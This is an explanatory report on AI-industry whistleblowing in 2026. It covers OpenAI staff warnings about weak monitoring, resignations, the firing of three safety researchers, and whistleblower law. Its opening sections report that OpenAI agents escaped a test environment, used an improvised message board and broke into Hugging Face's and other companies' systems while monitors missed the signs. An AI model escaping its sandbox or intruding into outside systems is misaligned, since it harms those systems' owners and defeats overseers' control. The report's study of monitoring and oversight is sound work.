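On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The *New York Times* revealed the exchange on 29 September, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried the opening of the *Times* article.

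The *Times* had seen the messages, which is good evidence that the workers gave the warning and got that answer. It quoted the workers without naming them because they were not authorized to speak publicly. Only their word supports the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures. "Ignored" is also slightly wrong, since the executives did reply. The most damaging detail for the company seems to be that the executives, as reported, answered with a deadline and did not argue that the monitoring was adequate.

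A longer Chinese account of the article, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), describes a wider pattern. The two employees said colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and the company either did nothing or moved too slowly. Outside researchers told similar stories under their own names. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI at first questioned Hacktron's methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, disparaged the firm's efforts in a shared Slack channel. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Dismissing a bug report is a different failing from monitoring a model poorly, but it makes the employees' description of the company easier to believe.

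Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and acts promptly on flaws that outsiders find. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety practices faster.

OpenAI had already conceded more than this in its August technical report on the breach. It said that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.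 A company has little reason to invent failures of this kind, so the admission supports the two employees more strongly than anything their colleagues said anonymously.

Staff at a large company warn about many things, and reporters hear mostly about the warnings that came true, so these two employees' warnings may look more prescient in hindsight than they did at the time. But the employees said that the company couldn't see what its models were doing, which could be true whether or not an accident followed. OpenAI later ran new monitoring tools on a replay of the incident, and the tools flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The replay probably overstates how well the tools would have worked, because it is easier to build an alarm once you know what it should have caught, but it does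 suggest that better monitoring could have helped.

The people who sent the emails had little legal protection. SB 53 would protect a complaint about weak monitoring only if the sender also said that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, because weak monitoring alone falls well short of the mass harm the law otherwise requires. Talking to the *Times* was not protected at all. Anonymity also helped them less than usual, because the executives who received the emails presumably know who sent them.

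Before the breach, the warning had no identifiable effect. OpenAI's actions that month can't be credited to the article either. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models, and the day before publication it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. Staff objections were now stopping a launch, after being overridden to meet a launch date earlier in the year. The obvious difference is that the Hugging Face breach had become widely known in between.

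Congress learned of the two employees' warnings from the article. In October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August reply to a letter from Casar, Constantin reported.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later.

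The letter had support from senior leaders at the labs. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic had itself called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On the day the letter came out, Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to such work under US government leadership, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

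An employee who signs a letter alongside her chief executive risks very little and reveals no secrets. The 2024 Right to Warn letter was harder to sign because it asked for something the signatories' employers had not offered. "We Will Not Be Divided", from earlier in 2026, was also harder to sign. In it, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, so the signatories were in effect asking their employers to turn down business.

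Still, the July letter made it safer for researchers to say in public that AI development may have to slow down, because the heads of research at two companies have signed a letter saying so. It does much less for someone who complains about her own employer's tests.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*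 (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. Within a day or so the post had more than 115 million views.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower, a loose use of the word because he did not reveal any hidden wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". People who cite his resignation as evidence of bad practice inside Anthropic are claiming more than he did.

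Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning was not new either. The reaction of people who still worked at Anthropic was unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger was giving his own opinion, and it would be surprising for a company to choose such a reply.

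Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He mentioned this to answer a common suspicion that talk of all-powerful AI is advertising, saying "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the suspicion about Anthropic, but he still has equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if frightening predictions raise the value of AI companies and lose if they lower it.

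### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson's criticism was narrower, and his old job makes it harder to dismiss. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he announced that he had quit and called the company's culture "broken".

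Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a product, looking for problems, then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to take the kind of care taken at nuclear plants, and Bloomberg headlined its report *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

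OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This doesn't really answer him, because he had already described OpenAI improving its safeguards after each failure. A better defence would be that some problems only show up in use, and that learning from small failures now does less damage than learning from large ones later. That defence is weaker after the Hugging Face incident, which Robinson also cited, because the agents there got out during internal tests, before any release.

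The essay appeared two days after OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch had reported no connection between the firings and Robinson's departure.

### Numbers, seniority and savings

Having many signers protects employees mainly by making each one a less likely target. If a company fired five of a letter's 1,134 signers at random, each would have about a 0.4% chance of being fired. But companies don't choose at random. The four employees Google fired in 2019 were active protesters, so large numbers protect the people who draft a letter and collect signatures much less than those who only sign it.

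Being hard to replace seems to protect critics more reliably than seniority does, since many senior people can be replaced. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how competition for a few elite researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave those researchers great leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

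OpenAI told Axios that what it sees in its own technology drives its policy positions. Curi's other sources said that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, so the employees may be taking credit for a change that was coming anyway. The Brockman donation is a more convincing example of employee influence, because the researchers had objected to that specific group. Even so, this leverage belongs to people who build models. A junior tester doesn't have it, and a vice president of policy, despite the grander title, is probably easier to replace than a model builder.

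Savings make it possible for employees to speak out, but critics then hold that wealth against them. After Robinson's essay, one social media user proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Disclosure would help readers see whether the person stands to gain or lose money from what they say, but being rich doesn't make Robinson wrong about launch schedules. The more serious problem is that if people mostly speak once they can afford to, the public will hear a lot from researchers with several years of vested equity and very little from contractors, recent hires and people on work visas.

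### Leaving or staying

An employee who resigns can no longer be fired, but she takes most of the same loss by leaving. For the hypothetical engineer in the earlier example, speaking up while employed had an expected cost of $720,000. If she finds another job first and then resigns, she avoids the year without pay but is certain to lose $2 million in equity, even after the new employer's grant. On money alone, quitting first makes sense only if she thinks her chance of being fired for speaking up is above about 83%, and the example assumed 30%. Resigning also doesn't free her from her confidentiality agreement. Coxon and Robinson both offered opinions and arguments rather than documents.

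On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a reasonable case for leaving. These companies depend on a small number of people, so a departure can hurt them in a way that an internal memo doesn't. Safety staff also improve their employer's reputation, which they may not want to do if executives overrule them whenever a launch is due. The two employees who wrote about monitoring had ample access and still lost the argument.

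A person who resigns loses her access the same day, and what she knows soon goes out of date. Someone who resigned from OpenAI in April could have said publicly that its monitoring was weak, but she would not have known that models reached the open internet in late May or that an alert went off on 27 June. She would also have been gone by late September, when researchers' objections helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the most worried employees are the ones who resign, the people left to argue about the next launch date will be less worried.

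I think much of the disagreement stems from differences in people's jobs. A researcher whom the company needs to train its next model might delay that model by leaving, and she can make her reasons public when she leaves. But when someone who reads the monitoring alerts leaves, the company has one fewer person to notice an escaped agent, and nothing slows down.

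## September to November 2026: the firing of three OpenAI safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and that the reasons they were given were pretexts. OpenAI has not published evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can only compare the two sides' statements and check them against the order of events.

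### Their work at OpenAI

Many AI models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and reading it sometimes lets them catch a model planning something its developer would not want. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a position paper with co-authors from across the industry. The paper called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". They mention the paper in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter they published after the firings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also co-wrote the paper.

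Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, studied why the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in OpenAI's new Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR when it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave the two groups six days, Nolan reported, which critics called too short.

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour. At OpenAI he ran such tests and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni says he also worked with top executives and the board on a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning readable.

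Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the letter, she also coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" letter popularised in July. "Pacing the Frontier" had 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI.

All three worked with outside researchers as part of their jobs, and Korbak and Balesni also worked on some of the company's most sensitive problems. This made them likely to be involved in any dispute over what OpenAI staff may tell safety groups.

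### The search for a leak

On 1 September The Information published an article about security concerns over the technique behind Astra. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning steps harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised a later *Wall Street Journal* report.

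That month, security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026) reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that the company found their chats with him set to disappearing messages, which deletes each message after a chosen time. The researchers deny giving confidential information to him or any other outsider, and Greenblatt has also denied the accusation.

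There are two suspicions, and either could be true without the other. One is that somebody told The Information about Astra. The three say they did not, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it. The other is that the three told Greenblatt about model designs.

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking employees to open or hand over their personal accounts and messages, and from punishing them for refusing an unlawful request. An exception lets employers request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation, if they use them only for that purpose. Looking for the source of a leak probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the exception lets security staff have an employee open the app in front of them, which a separate clause prohibits. At least some of the three researchers evidently agreed, since OpenAI learned how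 their chats were set up.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Suppose the investigators thought, before checking any phones, that there was a 10% chance that a particular researcher had leaked secrets. If 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages, and 60% of innocent safety researchers would too because many of them are careful about security, finding the setting switched on would raise that chance only to about 14%. People also use such tools to keep secrets inside a company, as Ilya Sutskever did when he emailed OpenAI's directors his 2023 memo about Sam Altman.

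OpenAI could still have had a good reason to object. A company that expects lawsuits or investigations has to preserve relevant messages, and OpenAI could expect both after the Hugging Face breach. By early October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed it over cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the safety practices of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the chats with Greenblatt concerned the breach, deleting them might have broken a company rule regardless of their exact content. Nothing OpenAI has published mentions such a rule.

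Some of what OpenAI wanted to protect was public within days of the article. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of its agents. The terms suggest a model that does part of its reasoning by repeating internal calculations instead of writing words. A researcher who used those terms in a message to Greenblatt on 10 September would have revealed little, but the same message in July could have been a serious breach. Describing how OpenAI made the technique work could have been a serious breach on either date. The dates and contents of the actual messages are not public.

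Press accounts also differ on what kind of information was involved. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported on 1 October that at least some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That would normally mean the computers and networks that models run on, but the *Journal*'s later report was about the design of the models themselves. The investigation may have covered both, or one reporter may have paraphrased a source loosely.

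### The date of the firings and the first reports

OpenAI most likely fired the three on Thursday 1 October. Free Press Journal gives that date, and Koch and his co-authors put the firings two days after the White House accord on AI of 29 September. Both might have used the date of the first news report. Free Press Journal also wrongly places the firings after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, an arrest that TechSpot dates to 9 October.

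The firings took place no later than Thursday 1 October, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, and probably no earlier than Monday 28 September. Korbak wrote on 8 October that the meeting had taken place "last week", and OpenAI used the same words the next day.

The claim that the three had given confidential information to an outside safety organisation came from the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). In the statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said only that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and didn't mention an outside group.

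The first version of the *Journal*'s article named nobody. A later version identified the three researchers, again citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their articles on the *Journal*'s, so all five outlets' accounts of the accusation came from one report.

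Reporters usually grant anonymity to protect employees who criticise a company. Here, anonymous sources named and accused three employees, who later responded under their own names. Readers could not tell whether the sources were executives, investigators or worried colleagues. OpenAI confirmed the firings the same day, but the sources' account of what the researchers had done is still disputed.

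### What each side says

The three published their four-page letter on 8 October, and each posted an explanation on X. They had addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to honour its promise to embed outside auditors and to protect open discussion. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR.

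OpenAI had responded to some of this before the letter became public. The company gave Huo a memo that an unnamed research leader had reportedly sent to staff on 7 October. In it, the leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company posted on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

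In the table, the reasons for each dismissal come from the researchers' own accounts of what OpenAI told them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he got nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" | Has not linked the firings to METR, and says the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
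| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT never acted on her request to remove it. She opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes | No specific reply |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it | No specific reply, beyond denying that the firings were about speaking out |

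Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI's position on METR is less clear. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't connect the firings with METR. But it told Huo that the mishandling "went beyond" the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, in Huo's paraphrase. This implies that some of the mishandling occurred in that work, so the statement fits Korbak's account better than it first seems to. METR declined to comment.

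In the statements quoted in news reports, none of the three says that OpenAI mentioned Greenblatt when it dismissed them, and the reason Wang describes has nothing to do with safety groups. Courts often treat it as a sign of pretext when an employer gives different reasons for a dismissal at different times. OpenAI can answer that its public reason has always been the handling of sensitive information, and that the three could have broken the same policy in different ways.

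OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". This could mean that they sent out secrets, or only that they sent out something harmless without the required approval. The researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and did not believe they had engaged with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also complained that conduct "considered normal last month" could now get people fired. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a strict written rule that its safety staff routinely ignored, with their managers' knowledge, until a leak embarrassed the company.

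Balesni's answer raises the same problem as Leopold Aschenbrenner's did in 2024. Aschenbrenner had also removed what he thought was sensitive, but OpenAI objected to a line he had left in. An employee who edits a document himself has to judge what is sensitive, and he may not know which details a competitor is missing, even though he may know the subject better than anyone in the legal department.

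OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because companies have to keep their designs from competitors and a leak had evidently occurred. But the company has asked the public to accept a serious accusation against three named people without saying what any of them did. The researchers have made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict from its records. This counts only slightly in their favour, because they may expect the company never to release those records.

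### What the law protects

In early October, before the Signal messages became public, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he had no firm opinion of the firings because he didn't know what the employees had shared or with whom. His general reading was that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press".

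This seems right for anything they told Greenblatt. Korbak and Balesni were very likely covered employees under SB 53, since they assessed dangerous behaviour in models, and Wang's work on safety cases probably qualified her too. But neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 protects reports to a researcher at another organisation. If the messages described model designs, OpenAI could also argue that Section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets applies.

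Korbak's conversations with METR are a little different, because OpenAI had invited METR in and made him the contact. Nothing he said within that assignment was a leak. But the law doesn't necessarily protect authorised conversations, and an at-will employer can dismiss someone because it dislikes how he carried out an assignment.

They might have a better claim based on what they said inside the company. According to Free Press Journal, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three had argued within OpenAI for AI systems that people can understand and outsiders can examine. If they argued only that a less readable model was a bad idea, the law probably did not protect them. But if one of them told a manager that releasing Astra would break a promise in OpenAI's published safety framework, both SB 53 and section 1102.5 would cover that as a report of a likely SB 53 violation. The Midas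 Project has publicly alleged such a violation over the Astra releases. No public evidence shows that any of the three made this argument to a manager.

With such a report, the contributing-factor test would apply and OpenAI would bear the stricter burden of proof. California's presumption of retaliation within 90 days might also help the researchers. The 90 days before 1 October began on 3 July, so they would cover the whole Hugging Face investigation and the weeks before Astra's release.

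OpenAI's promise not to retaliate doesn't cover conversations with independent safety groups. The company's 2024 concessions on exit agreements and vested equity probably helped the three researchers more than that promise did. Before then, a dismissed researcher who attacked the company on X might have put most of their savings at risk.

Many supporters call the three researchers whistleblowers, but the word doesn't fit well with their defence. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing normal work with outside experts and revealed nothing confidential, and Wang says she opened an email by mistake. If they are right, OpenAI may have treated them very unfairly, but they had not blown the whistle outside the company before it fired them. The letter to the oversight bodies is closer to whistleblowing, but they wrote it after the firings.

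### What the timing shows

The order of events partly helps OpenAI's case. The investigation reportedly grew out of an article published on 1 September, so the company had a real leak to look into. The two employees' Hugging Face warnings are unlikely to have prompted it, because the *New York Times* did not publish them until 29 September. The warnings could still have affected the final decision two days later, but nothing public connects the three researchers with the *Times* article.

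OpenAI had also known their views for a long time. It hired people who were already arguing that AI reasoning should stay readable, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, had put his name to the same paper. He also signed "Pacing the Frontier", so Wang's connection with that campaign is a weak explanation for her dismissal. However, a principle is easier to support before it requires any sacrifice. According to Koch and his co-authors, Pachocki said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", and two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it says is harder to monitor. People who kept raising the issue in September were objecting to a product the company had just started selling.

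Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI dismissed them about a month after METR's report on it. Their supporters find this suspicious, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because safety researchers who deal with outside groups have more chances both to leak to them and to annoy their managers. Either an honest investigation of leaks to a safety organisation or a campaign to punish such researchers would therefore tend to lead to people like Korbak and Balesni.

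Koch and his co-authors see a contradiction with OpenAI's public promises. On 12 September Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", and on 29 September OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, in which companies committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, the company fired the employee who was its contact with one such evaluator. This was awkward, but a company can promise to share information through agreed channels and still punish people for sharing it in other ways. A company planning to retaliate would also probably not have chosen that week. OpenAI may have thought its evidence was strong, or the people running the investigation may not have been thinking about the accord.

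The timing makes the leak investigation a credible reason for the firings. But the timing can't show whether the investigation was the only reason, or whether less outspoken employees would have kept their jobs after doing the same things.

### Which records would decide it

Wang's account would be the easiest to check. If she asked IT to remove her access to the mailbox, there should be a dated request, and the mail system should have recorded what she opened and when. Records of a request made months earlier, one opened message and a report a few minutes later would support nearly all of her account, but forty opened messages would be very hard to explain.

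The most important evidence for Korbak and Balesni is their messages. A single message to Greenblatt containing unpublished details of a model's design would nearly prove the case against its sender. Failing to find one would prove less, because the chats were set to delete automatically. The messages are probably gone from Greenblatt's phone too, since Signal's timer deletes them on both sides. METR and OpenAI should still have many of Korbak's exchanges about the investigation, unless those were also deleted.

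A court would then have to compare those messages with the rules in force when the researchers sent them. If Balesni's manager had approved the material he shared, or had received copies for months without objecting, OpenAI's claim that its policies were "clear" would be much weaker. The court would also want to know how many other employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers, how many still had access to mailboxes they no longer needed, and how OpenAI treated them.

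The messages between the people who made the decision would be the best evidence of motive. If they discussed only the leak, OpenAI's account would look strong. If somebody wrote that the three had caused too much trouble over Astra, the company would have difficulty defending the firings even if every violation was real. OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish all this, including trade secrets and the privacy of the people involved, but it could let an independent lawyer read the file and publish a conclusion, as its board did after Altman's removal in 2023.

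### Testimony about a chilling effect

The researchers wrote that statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang said people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. She said the lesson of the firings was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

This is mostly second-hand testimony from three people who had left OpenAI a week earlier and were in dispute with it. They probably heard from frightened colleagues, who would have had little reason to say so in public. But their statements can't show how many people were afraid, or whether anyone held back a particular warning. OpenAI could provide better evidence by comparing the number of concerns its staff raised in the months before and after October, but it doesn't publish those figures.

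The firings could silence people even if OpenAI's account is correct. A colleague who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of her own conversations are safe. The cautious response is to stop talking to outside researchers about anything interesting, including subjects the company would be happy for her to discuss. The memo's assurance that nobody loses a job for raising concerns doesn't tell her which information is too sensitive to share. A few anonymised examples of what is and isn't allowed would help her more.

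### The letter from House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar reacted within days of the first report, before any of the three had commented. "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he wrote on X. "What are they hiding?" On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November.

They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. (According to the letter, the company had paused the training, testing and tool use of those models.)

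The questions were good, but the letter's opening went further than the evidence. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group", which came close to accepting the accusation against the researchers. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contact with such groups, but Wang says she heard a different reason, and all three deny sharing anything confidential.

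OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by 13 November or in the three weeks after it, though it may have replied in private. It did respond to a letter about security incidents that Casar and dozens of other members of Congress had sent on 10 August. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released that reply on 2 September and called it insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not handed over the logs the members had asked for. Casar would presumably have released an answer about the firings too, although he might have waited if it was incomplete. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply, because a letter from members of Congress is not a subpoena.

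No lawsuit over the dismissals seems to have become public by early December either. That is weak evidence about the strength of the researchers' case, because employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5 and a year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner. A complaint to an agency could also stay out of the news for months. The researchers might also consider suing for defamation, since OpenAI named them when it announced that they had broken its policies, but they would probably have to prove the statement false. If their contracts require arbitration, a private arbitrator could decide much of the dispute, and the public might never see the investigators' file.

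## To December 2026: federal bills, outside evaluators and the dispute over what to protect

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI companies, but a bill that would create one has been before Congress since May 2025. Senator Charles Grassley introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Similar protections have since appeared in an amendment to the annual defence bill and in a draft of a much broader AI law. S. 1792 would not protect an employee who told a reporter or an outside safety group about a danger, and supporters of whistleblowers disagree about whether any law should protect such disclosures.

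### What S. 1792 would protect

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for reporting any of these, if she reasonably believed that it had occurred:

- a lapse in security that could let someone steal AI technology as advanced as the best then available
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
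- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

LawAI considers the protection for warnings of danger the most important part, because the employee doesn't have to identify a law that was broken. She also doesn't have to predict a minimum number of victims, as she does when she reports a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53.

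The security provision would also have helped in some earlier disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him for sending board members a memo about its weak defences against theft. He would have had a good claim under S. 1792 if a court accepted that the directors were "working for" the company, as the bill requires.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not safety is part of their job. It applies to any business that pays them, so a hospital that uses AI to read scans would have the same duties as OpenAI.

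They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could go to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believed had authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill refers to "the appropriate regulatory official" without naming one, and no federal agency has general responsibility for the safety of AI models. An employee would probably have to ask a lawyer where to send her report.

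The bill's supporters have been most concerned about the words "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

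This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would only have to show that she had good grounds to think the response was inadequate. Timing is the more serious problem. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a new agent could probably escape from its test environment, and tells her manager that afternoon. The company has only just heard, so it has not yet failed to respond. If it fires her on Tuesday, its lawyers can argue that she reported a danger and not a violation. A judge might answer that using such a weak test environment was the failure, but Congress could avoid the argument by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

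Documents raise a similar problem. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, and a company could argue that copying its confidential files was not lawful. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected legal violations. An employee could therefore be fairly safe telling a senator that a test was dangerous but legal, and less safe handing over the results.

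### Complaints, courts and remedies

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Gitau and colleagues list the time limit as six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the employee learned the important facts. Those limits apply only to the lawsuit. The employee must file a complaint first, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that. Instead, it adopts the procedures of a law for airline workers, which allows 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss that deadline and lose her claim.

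The airline law also supplies the contributing-factor test and the stricter burden of proof on the employer. S. 1792 explicitly applies these standards only to complaints to the department and doesn't specify which test a court should use. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act explicitly applies the same burdens in court. Judges would probably read S. 1792 that way too, but Wallen Lawson's case against PPG had to go to California's highest court to settle a similar question. Adding a sentence to the bill that specifies the test for courts would prevent another such dispute.

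An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. The department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. No contract could take these rights away, and she could not be forced into arbitration first.

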